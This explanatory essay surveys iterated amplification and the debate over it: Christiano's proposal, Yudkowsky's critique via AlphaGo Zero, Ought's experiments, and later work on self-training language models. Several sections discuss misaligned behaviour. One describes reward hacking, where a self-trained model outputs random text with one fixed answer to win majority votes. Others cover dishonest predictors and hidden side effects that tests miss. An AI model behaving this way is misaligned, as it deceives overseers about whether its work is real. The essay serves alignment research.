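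By 2021, Paul Christiano was looking for a replacement for part of iterated amplification. *My research methodology* treats the story about hidden knowledge as the method's big remaining limitation and proposes *imitative generalization* as a possible answer. Developers would search for a model of the world that predicts the data and that people can understand with their assistants' help, instead of letting training find one that no human can read. He then described a way this could fail too. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding any strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of disaster.

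Christiano's latest detailed assessment seems to be in an exchange with Wei Dai, some time after OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would try to build a human-level automated alignment researcher within four years. He thought that iterated amplification was unlikely to keep working as systems became more capable without major conceptual progress. An important obstacle was *obfuscated arguments*, which are wrong somewhere but have so many steps that nobody can find the mistake. He saw little sign yet that these would be a practical problem for systems only modestly better than humans.

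He also said that breaking down tasks was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the main AI laboratories, and that his main regret was trying it too early, with GPT-3. He described the central task as turning computing power into better intelligence without compromising alignment. Since that interests everyone who builds AI, he thought people could reasonably disagree about whether alignment researchers should leave it to others. But he considered success at it one of the major factors in whether AI kills everyone, and therefore thought it reasonable for alignment researchers to work on it and speed it up.

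## The view that the comparison with AlphaGo Zero misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification look alike, writing in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the network learned by "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification". But he didn't think the program's success was a reason to expect Christiano's proposal to work. In Go, the rules of the game keep the loop aimed at winning. Christiano's version relies instead on the assumption that aligned agents can be combined into something more capable that is still aligned. If Yudkowsky is right, alignment theory's contribution to the loop was an assumption that nobody had shown to be true.

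Yudkowsky wrote out his argument in March 2018, and MIRI published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing his own misunderstanding of the proposal. Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his account of Christiano's current views.

### What keeps a Go program aimed at winning

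Yudkowsky starts from the fact that researchers understand tree search. They know why a search plays better when its network has learned from earlier searches, though it doesn't play as well as a search that actually went that much wider and deeper. He says the system keeps playing to win because of "the crisp formal loss function at the end of the MCTS".

AlphaGo Zero uses the result of the game mainly in training, rather than at the end of each search. This doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because the rules of Go still decide who won.

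He then imagines a Go program without any such check. It is a recurrent neural network (RNN), which applies the same calculation to its own internal state again and again, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone could amplify and distill it like this:

1. Run the RNN for 100 steps from a position and record its internal state.
2. Train a second network to produce that state directly.
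3. Start the RNN from the second network's output and run it for another 200 steps.
4. Train the second network to produce the new state, and continue in the same way.

If the training were perfect, the second network would now give the result of 300 steps at once. But suppose the RNN stops improving after 250 steps and keeps wrongly evaluating a group of stones as safe. Further rounds only train the second network to reproduce this error in fewer steps. Losing games doesn't correct it, because the setup doesn't use the results of games. The RNN may have been "trying to win" at the start, but the loop can only produce what the RNN would have reached by itself with unlimited time.

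Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person had only a short time. So the two men disagree about how good that limit is when a human does the thinking. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero doesn't settle this, because a tree search with unlimited time could follow every line of play to the end of the game and play perfectly, but nobody knows whether unlimited human thought has a comparable guarantee.

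Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But as he understood the scheme, the first agents would be less intelligent than an average human, and each simulated person could work for only one day, since nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

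### Aligned parts and the system they form

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English and sits in a room full of written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, she writes replies that make sense to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that neither she nor the whole system understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even if she doesn't, so a property of the parts need not carry over to the whole. He sees no reason to expect alignment to carry over more reliably than a lack of understanding does.

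Yudkowsky had once asked Christiano what a large amplified system would look like before a network learned to imitate it. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that an agent's good intentions apply only to what it understands. If the English speaker in Searle's Chinese room is copying a restaurant order, she can't ask for the dish she would like, because she doesn't know that it is an order.

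Yudkowsky's test case was *Hessian-free optimization*, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing the full table of them. Suppose each agent starts the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. Some ideas from calculus have everyday equivalents, such as acceleration for a second derivative, but he thought this method had none good enough for an engineer to use. If the agents invent it anyway, he argued, they must be carrying out steps of a larger program that none of them understands. Even if they were all kind people with permission to break the rules when they saw something wrong, they wouldn't know when to object, because they couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil.

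Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes in the system that select for something its users don't want. He aimed to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This approach still assumes that combining the agents adds no harmful selection, but that is a narrower assumption than that alignment carries over, and researchers can at least look for the processes it rules out.

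In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, one reader accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, when even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano answered that removing it was a goal. He also thought employees were a poor comparison, because evolution has shaped people to pursue their own ends. He listed three pressures that worried him:

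- The people in the system may have to use powerful optimization to stay competitive, and may be unable to align it.
- Ideas that are good at spreading from person to person may take over, whether or not they are true or useful.
- Some people in the system may start scheming towards goals of their own, either at random or in particular situations.

AlphaGo Zero's success provides little evidence about any of these. Its search involves no people who could spread ideas to one another, and its makers wanted it to optimize for winning as much as possible.

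### How finely people can divide the work

The Hessian-free example also raises the question of whether many short-lived workers could invent such a thing. Christiano offered to investigate this by experimenting with simple tasks, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought that he and Yudkowsky could find tasks on which their intuitions differed.

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's earlier version of the example, which used calculus, by arguing that people can divide anything they can write down formally among many workers, each of whom checks or extends a small part. In his view, a trained mathematician's intuition mostly reaches the same conclusions faster. He saw that this answer leads to another problem, because workers who handle a theory only as symbols may not notice if it contains an optimizer with aims of its own. So even if he is right that the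 group can do calculus, Yudkowsky can still ask how anyone in it would know what the calculus was being used for.

Another reader doubted that any division of labour could replace a year of work by an outstanding scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, because a newcomer might take a day or two to absorb what the others had learned and spend the rest of the week adding to it. With ten minutes each, newcomers would have no time to absorb anything and would have to act as "human transistors" for a machine whose thinking nobody could follow. The reader considered such thinking unsafe. On this account, how long each person works matters for alignment as well as for capability.

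A third reader returned to games with the example of a group of people who carry out a tree search by passing messages, each responsible for one position. If they all do their jobs faithfully, the move they choose depends on whether tree search is a good method and how well they evaluate the final positions, not on their own values. The reader objected that amplification therefore passes "the alignment buck" to the strategy for combining the pieces, which seemed just as hard to align as a single powerful AI. Christiano partly accepted this. He agreed that replacing a flash of insight with a brute-force search only exchanges the problem of finding a good solution for that of evaluating solutions securely, but he hoped the second problem would be easier to divide into safe pieces.

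In a newsletter summary quoted in the same thread, Rohin Shah said one of his two main worries about the scheme was that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed. This was a weak intuition, and he was optimistic that experiments would show whether it was right.

### The part that Yudkowsky considered new

Yudkowsky thought iterated amplification was original in its suggestion that a system could avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning by imitating people exactly, rather than in its loop. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily reward an AI for writing one, because anyone can run it and see whether it works. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and a test that only counts solved cubes wouldn't detect this. The developer wants a program optimized for solving cubes and for nothing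 else, which is much harder to test. An exact imitation of a trustworthy human would solve the problem, since its output would have only the properties that the human's own output has.

A Go program hardly faces this difficulty, because its makers only want its moves to help it win. This is another reason AlphaGo Zero's success is weak evidence about tasks with a measure of success that captures less of what people want.

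However, Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would be harder to build than superhuman ability. Making a program that scholars can't distinguish from the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is harder than making one that beats him. A network that can imitate people this well would be a powerful and possibly dangerous AI before the loop began. If developers settle for a rougher imitation, they need to know which properties it has lost. A copy of Christiano that differed from him only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that merely passed for human might still do harm that humans can't detect.

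Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it, so he didn't expect to use the idea Yudkowsky most admired in its pure form. He planned to have a smarter overseer, who could see some of the agent's internal workings, look for hidden side effects, and to use other techniques to find or rule out situations where the agent would behave badly. He said that if someone convinced him that either part was impossible, he would largely conclude that he was doomed.

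They had also discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one was honest, and testing them wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take. If a dishonest predictor gives its harmful messages a total probability of one in a million, each comparison with a real human multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.999999. A million comparisons therefore reduce the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million by about 1,000. Allowing for predictors that gain an early lead by luck, he arrived at 14 million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of human work. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need far fewer comparisons for each bad predictor, but he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was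 unacceptable and said that even a tenfold one was almost totally doomed.

Yudkowsky concluded that the proposal couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, and said that he couldn't point to any MIRI paper that would work to align a powerful AI either. Christiano replied that any other approach to alignment, including MIRI's, would face most of the same difficulties. His reply is a good reason to keep working on the proposal, but it doesn't make AlphaGo Zero evidence for it.

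### Steiner's point about finished games

Charlie Steiner reached a similar conclusion in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He pointed out that even random play produces a winner, and argued that tree search works as amplification because this real result keeps the network's move probabilities "from departing reality entirely".

At first Steiner also thought that the model in Christiano's scheme would search for an answer that correctly predicts itself, with no guarantee that such an answer exists or is any good. He later added a note admitting a "big oops", because he had realized that the tree in iterated amplification is a tree of subquestions. He said this made the analogy with AlphaGo Zero much tighter, but he still thought the difference in signals mattered.

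Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether the model is also grounded, since the chain of consultations eventually reaches a human who has no model to consult. Steiner agreed that this helps when the program collects training data. He argued that it doesn't help during amplification, whereas a simulated game of Go has a winner. That contrast isn't quite right, because AlphaGo Zero's grounding also comes mainly from its training data, which consists of finished self-play games.

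The two sources of grounding still differ in what they can correct. A finished game tests the program's hardest decisions, including those no human would understand. An unaided human can answer only easy questions, and correct answers to those don't reveal a faulty rule for combining them, such as the one for odd powers in the permutation example.

Christiano conceded in reply to Steiner that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded". This was part of his reason for running experiments, so he evidently did not treat DeepMind's result as enough evidence that his own loop would be stable.

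### Mennen's middle position

AlexMennen thought the analogy could still be useful if people stopped measuring Go programs only by how often they win. A program that tries to win but loses to moderately skilled players is aligned but not very capable. Someone could build a capable but misaligned program by giving tree search a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. It would be very good at reaching positions that the network rates highly but that have nothing to do with winning.

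Mennen observes that when AlphaGo Zero's value estimates are wrong, its search does to some extent favor moves that lead to overrated positions. But searching further from those positions also corrects the estimates. He concludes that search makes the program both more capable and more aligned, while retraining the policy network reduces both, because the network copies the search imperfectly. The program still improves overall because the gains from search are larger than the losses from retraining.

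He recommends the same standard for iterated amplification. The human overseer should make the system more aligned in each amplification step. Distillation may make it somewhat less aligned, as long as the next amplification step can correct any problem this causes. This standard is less demanding than Christiano's induction, which requires each newly trained agent to be aligned.

The account depends on the value network learning from the results of games. Suppose the network favours whichever player has more stones on the left half of the board, and the program makes no use of the game's result. The network is instead trained on the average ratings that the search finds. The search gets better at putting stones on the left. Examining later positions confirms the network's ratings, because the same network rates those positions, and the policy network learns to play for the left half from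 the start. By Mennen's definitions, the program becomes more capable in every round but never more aligned. If the value network is again trained on who won, its ratings start to move towards the chance of winning.

Search alone doesn't make a Go program more aligned. It can correct a bad estimate if the network judges later positions better, but it can't correct a mistake the network makes in all of them. AlphaGo Zero corrects such mistakes by training on the results of finished games, which Mennen's division of the loop leaves out. He assigns alignment gains to amplification and losses to distillation, but AlphaGo Zero's training step causes both. It loses some alignment by copying the search imperfectly and gains some by learning from who won.

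In iterated amplification, the human has to provide the correction instead. She is better placed to do this than Yudkowsky's RNN, because the loop doesn't train her and she brings the same values to every round. But she can only correct what she notices. Suppose each distillation adds 2 units of error and each amplification removes half of the total. The error settles at 4 units after each distillation and 2 after each amplification, which fits Mennen's picture. Now suppose she can't notice 5% of the new error. The visible part settles at 3.8 units after each distillation. If the hidden mistakes don't cancel out, the hidden part grows by 0.1 units per round. After 38 rounds the two parts are equal, and from then on most of the error is hidden from her.

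## Evidence on whether the loop works without an outside reward

Christiano and colleagues consider the lack of an external objective the key difference between iterated amplification and ExIt. Whether alignment theory added a working method to the game researchers' ExIt therefore depends on whether a model can keep improving for many rounds without an outside score to correct its mistakes. The 2018 experiments with permutations and graphs can't settle this, because a program supplied true answers to the easiest questions and a correct rule for combining them.

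### What can replace the score

Suppose a model is learning to count the primes below 1,000. With a *true score*, a program counts the primes and rewards the model for answering 168. With a *proxy*, the model answers the question 32 times and training rewards the most common answer. With *human combination*, a person asks the model how many primes are in each block of a hundred and adds up the ten answers, and the model is trained to give her total.

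Now suppose the model wrongly counts 1 as a prime and answers 169. The true score corrects this. The proxy rewards the mistake if 169 is the most common answer. The person also gets 169, unless she asks whether 1 is a prime and knows that it isn't. Iterated amplification relies on a person to combine the model's answers, so experiments with a true score or a proxy are only indirect evidence about it.

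Researchers still need correct answers to measure how much a model has learned. Testing a model this way doesn't give it an outside reward, as long as nothing in training depends on the test.

### Can people solve problems in pieces?

Human combination can't train a model unless people can divide hard questions. Ought, a non-profit research organization, investigated whether they can between 2018 and 2020, mostly with human participants. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, whose answers arrive immediately. Each copy can call on 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such a system could and couldn't do.

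In the autumn of 2018, Ought organized a relay on math and programming puzzles. Each participant worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, or about 70 minutes of work per puzzle. They solved four of the puzzles. Some of the participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, so the failures don't show that dividing the work was the problem.

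One participant wrote in the comments on *solving math problems by relay* that some turns began with a ten-page document of earlier attempts, which took the whole ten-minute turn to read. The participant's most productive turns began with a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. According to the write-up, the relay was less efficient than one person working alone. The organizer drew no larger conclusion because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have been at fault.

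Ought also held seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people split questions into subquestions. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and allowed about 90 seconds for each piece of work. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes per question, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice. It described the approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and thought these experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

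### From solving to judging

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and interesting tasks had needed enormous trees of subquestions. Demonstrations are also not enough to train a model that can't copy them exactly, because they don't show which departures from a demonstration are worse than others.

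In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review. She could read at most 650 characters, so she had to question two experts who had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead her. Whenever she asked a question, a new judge chose between the experts' replies in the same way. The experts couldn't lie about quotations, so the text of the review provided some outside truth.

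The trees of questions became very large here too. In an extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a final answer. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to copy how people divide questions. One system split questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?", looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of them correctly. On estimation problems, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence. Current models are much stronger than GPT-2, so the figures no longer indicate what a model could learn.

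Ought (2020) then tested arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument, and the method accepted the claim only if every step seemed valid.

Judges who saw only the claim were right 55% of the time. Adding quotations raised this to 65%, and adding subclaims raised it to 69%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. With subclaims, the method accepted one of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones.

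These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the results. With three other settings, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought said it couldn't tell from the results whether subclaims improved on quotations alone. It called the method brittle because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were adults and that one had finished college, but no short quotation could show this. In iterated amplification, a model trained on a verdict that accepted this claim would learn a false answer, even if every judge had reasoned sensibly about the text she saw.

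All of these experiments tested how people combine answers. Many split questions into several levels, but Ought never trained a model on the combined answers and put it back into the loop. The experiments show that dividing work is slow and prone to error when the helpers are people with a few minutes each. A model that answers instantly would remove most of the delay, but it wouldn't restore context that the pieces leave out.

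### Summarizing a book from summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used human feedback to fine-tune GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Novels suited the purpose because a person needs many hours to read a whole book and judge one summary of it.

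People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. When they judged a summary of a long section of a novel, they could rely on the model's summaries of its parts, so they worked quickly without reading the book. This is amplification in Christiano's sense, because the model helps a person supervise a task too large to supervise alone.

The model's summaries were sensible but usually worse than summaries written by people, matching their quality for about 5% of books. A second model, given only the summaries, got competitive results on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about books and film scripts, so the summaries must have kept much of the plot.

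This is better evidence than Ought's that human combination can train a model on a task beyond what one person can easily check. But people kept supplying judgments, and the method divided every book the same way. The finished model still has to summarize a new book section by section, whereas X in iterated amplification is supposed to learn to produce the final result in one step. Later steps also can't recover what an earlier summary leaves out. If the summary of chapter 2 omits a borrowed knife, the summary of the whole book can't explain why the knife matters in chapter 30.

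### Learning from a majority vote

A language model can also amplify itself without a person. If it answers a question many times, the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the true answers. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The model gives 64 answers to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. The votes that define the reward change as the model changes. The method has amplification, distillation and repetition, but it rewards agreement with the most common answer as a proxy for correctness.

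On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for American high-school students, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the true answers. Training on one set of problems also improved results on others, so the model hadn't just memorized its votes.

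At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, but 92% of rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call the cause a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 7, and the model answers 3 twice, 7 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 3, the most common answer. The seven other numbers correctly get no reward, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

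But the three errors matter most. Both answers of 3 get a reward, and the correct answer, 7, gets none. Training therefore makes 3 more likely on this problem and every other answer less likely, including 7. A reward accuracy of 92% mostly reflects how many different wrong answers the model gave. It doesn't mean that the model learned something true from 92% of its attempts.

### Why votes can raise scores without adding ability

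Consider a model that faces ten problems. On six of them, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and no other answer as often. On the other four, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.2}{10} = 32\%.$$

Suppose training then makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem. It now gets the first six right every time and the other four wrong every time, so its accuracy is 60%. That is nearly double the original figure, but the untrained model could also have reached 60% by answering each problem many times and taking the most common answer. Training has let the model use an existing ability with one answer per problem instead of many. It has also removed the right answers that the model sometimes gave to the last four problems.

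*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons voting can go wrong. The model's most common answer may be wrong, as on the last four problems, or it may be right but lose the vote in a small sample. If one wrong answer came up 30% of the time on each of the first six problems, it would beat the right answer in about 20% of votes with 32 samples, but only about 1.5% with 320. On the last four problems, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the right answer is not always the most common one, especially on complex tasks, and that voting discards any useful information in the other answers.

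This account doesn't fully explain the results of Zuo and colleagues. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. Some wrong majority votes must have become right, so practice on some problems must have helped with others.

The improvement could still come from better habits in writing answers, without the model learning any new mathematics. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty and found that, before training, the smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program cut off any reply at 3,072. After training, its replies to these problems averaged 624 tokens and it scored 71.2%. A model that does worse on easy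 problems than on harder ones can probably solve many of the problems it gets wrong. Its replies may have run past the limit, or may not have stated an answer that the program could read. Learning to finish within the limit would help on every problem and would also improve the votes.

The results for weaker models fit this explanation. Four models began below 2% on AIME 2024, and none finished above 3.3%, which is one problem out of 30. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing scores 25%, one of the two models specialized in math rose from 24.9% to 26.1%, and the other fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails if a model has too little prior knowledge of the task.

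### What happens when the voting continues

Zuo and colleagues wrote that majority voting reduces the risk of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. But Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used essentially the same reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and found that longer training on more problems leads to reward hacking. In each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers compared this model with one trained by reinforcement learning on the true answers, and tested both on competition problems that neither had trained on.

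Majority voting and training on true answers improved the model at about the same rate at first. On two of the three training sets, majority voting roughly matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, majority voting peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while training on true answers kept producing slow gains. The model had seen about 6,400 to 9,600 problems by the peak, so the decline began before it had gone through the set once. On a set of 12,000 easier problems, the decline came after more than two passes.

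As the model's accuracy fell, its reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal strategy. If the model answers 7 to everything, every vote is unanimous and every answer earns the full reward.

Samuel's 1959 checkers program risked the same self-consistent but useless solution. AlphaGo Zero can't stay in one because its value network is trained to predict the actual winner. Here, training measures only agreement, so it doesn't move the model away from such a solution.

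Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model quickly settled on one answer to each problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suspect that training stopped there because unanimous votes leave nothing to learn. A large set, they think, keeps supplying new problems and rewards the model for giving the same answer to all of them. This may be why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, reported stable improvement.

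Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest is to stop training at the peak, which they could find using the true answers to 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. This works well, but it reintroduces a small amount of true scoring. A second remedy is to train only on the easiest third of the problems. Researchers can choose these without true answers by taking the problems on which the model's answers agree most often. The model then kept improving over three passes and came close to the results of training on all the true answers.

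The third remedy is the most relevant to iterated amplification. The team had the untrained model vote once on every problem, saved the results, and trained on those fixed answers. Training became much more stable, and the final model was about as good as one that kept voting as it learned. In this experiment, one round of amplification gave nearly all the benefit. Updating the votes added little and made collapse more likely, although the loop is supposed to work because better models provide better training data.

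Later researchers found similar problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that reward themselves often collapse. Its method compares answers across different views of the same data and separates the reward from the current version of the model, much as the 2018 experiments used a slower copy of X. This makes training more stable, but a mistake that all the views share would still pass as correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when the majority is small. Its method rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

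*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more popular, and wins later votes by a larger margin. It proposes having a tool check the answers. This replaces part of the proxy with a true score to the extent that the tool gets its results independently of the model.

### LADDER keeps a checker

*LADDER* (2025) trains a model to solve integrals, a task in which a computer can check a proposed answer numerically. The model takes a problem it can't solve, writes a series of simpler variants, and learns by solving those first. On undergraduate integration problems, accuracy rose from 1% to 82%. With further practice on variants of the test problems themselves, the system scored 90% on the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. (LADDER also calls this last step TTRL, but it keeps the checker, and Zuo and colleagues'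 method doesn't.)

A gain from 1% to 82% is much larger than any that Zuo and colleagues reported for a model that started near zero. The checker is a likely reason. Suppose a model has to integrate $xe^x$, and most of its attempts give $(x+1)e^x$. A majority vote would reward this wrong answer, but a checker can reject it because it puts the area under the curve between 0 and 1 at about 4.44, while a numerical estimate gives about 1. The right answer, $(x-1)e^x$, passes even if it came up only once in a hundred attempts, and training can then make it more common.

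LADDER is relevant to amplification because it recursively breaks problems down into easier variants, but the model uses these variants for practice and doesn't have to combine their answers to solve the original problem. Because it uses easier problems and a true score, LADDER is closer to ExIt than to Christiano's proposal. It suggests that easier problems help a great deal when something can check the answers, but it doesn't show how much they help without such a check.

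### An experiment that would decide the matter

The studies leave a gap that no one of them fills.

| Study | Signal | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True answers to the easiest questions, and a correct rule for combining answers | No human combined the answers |
| Ought | Human combination | No model trained repeatedly on the combined answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Human combination, with human ratings | The model still works through each book in pieces |
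| Zuo and colleagues | Proxy | Votes may only bring out existing ability |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Proxy | A failure of voting need not be a failure of human combination |
| LADDER | True score | The checker corrects the model |

A decisive experiment would have people combine the model's answers to subquestions over several rounds, on tasks whose true answers exist but are not used in training. For example, researchers could ask what a long computer program will print for a given input, then run the program to check the answer. The people in the loop would see only short pieces of code and the model's answers to their subquestions. A second network could learn to imitate them, as $H'$ does.

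Before training, the researchers would ask the model each test question 1,000 times and set aside the questions it never got right. The answers would have to be hard to guess, such as a page of printed output. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time.

The model would then go through at least five rounds, with new questions in each. Nobody would be allowed to use the true answers to choose settings, discard bad questions or decide when to stop. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as Ought's cutoffs, or the early stopping that Shafayat and colleagues used.

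For comparison, other copies of the model would train with the same amount of computation on true scores, majority votes, or human-combined answers saved after the first round. If the main version began to solve questions it had never got right, and kept solving more of them after the version with saved answers stopped improving, iterated amplification would work as a method of its own. If only the version with true scores kept improving, the loop would seem to need an outside score.

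That second result could also mean that the people had chosen poor subquestions. The researchers could test this by giving them true answers to all their subquestions. If the people then reached the right conclusions, the fault would lie in the model's answers or its training. If they still reached wrong ones, it would lie in how people divide the questions and combine the answers, and more rounds of training couldn't repair it.

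## Evidence on whether alignment survives repeated amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification works as intended only if the model stays aligned through every round of training. Neither the ExIt paper nor the AlphaGo Zero paper claims that training preserves alignment. Christiano's two lemmas, on oversight and on bootstrapping, state what would have to be true for alignment to last. Nobody seems to have tested them by running his loop for several rounds and measuring whether the model still tries to do what people want. The evidence so far comes from arithmetic, experiments on single steps, and loops that resemble Christiano's but have no human in them.

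### How fast small errors grow

Christiano's warning that small risks can grow from round to round applies even if each answer needs only a few calls. Suppose one call to a model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, an amplified answer takes five calls, one harmful reply spoils it, and distillation copies the failure rate exactly. If $\epsilon_n$ is the failure rate after $n$ rounds, then

$$\epsilon_{n+1} = 1 - (1 - \epsilon_n)^5.$$

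| Rounds | Original calls that must all go well | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 12% |
| 4 | 625 | 46% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 96% |

After five rounds, almost every answer is harmful, even though each round only combined five answers and copied the result. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the person combining the answers never notices a harmful one.

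### Voting among copies

In October 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, which combines agents that usually behave well into a system that fails less often than any of them. The simplest way is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon) + \epsilon^3 = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3.$$

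This turns 0.1% into 0.0003%. An answer built from five such votes fails about 0.0015% of the time, so the model is more reliable after the round than before. Each answer now takes fifteen calls instead of five. In this setup, the failure rate keeps falling from round to round if it starts below about 7%.

Open-ended questions rarely have one right answer for a majority to agree on, so in Christiano's own version, three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the program picks at random among those with the most votes. Groups with two bad agents are very rare, but a group has one with probability of about $3\epsilon$. Picking a proposal at random would choose the bad agent's a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to $\epsilon$. The vote therefore helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals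 better than chance. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't agree, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

The scheme also fails if the bad agent is much smarter than the others, because it can persuade them. Long tasks are also difficult because three good agents may have three different plans, and once the group has taken the first step of one plan, only the agent who proposed it knows how to continue. The group would have to write down a shared plan that any of them could continue.

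Arguing takes time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so this step costs some capability. Christiano worked out when the trade is worth making. Say that capability amplification adds $\Delta'$ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, while reliability amplification costs $\Delta$ units and divides the failure rate by $R$. The two can make progress together if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

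For example, if one step adds 10 units and multiplies the failure rate by 5, and the other subtracts 3 units and divides the failure rate by 10, doing both adds 7 units and halves the failure rate. If voting divided the failure rate by only 1.2, it would take about nine votes, subtracting 27 units, to offset the fivefold increase in failures from one gain of 10 units. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some method could meet the condition.

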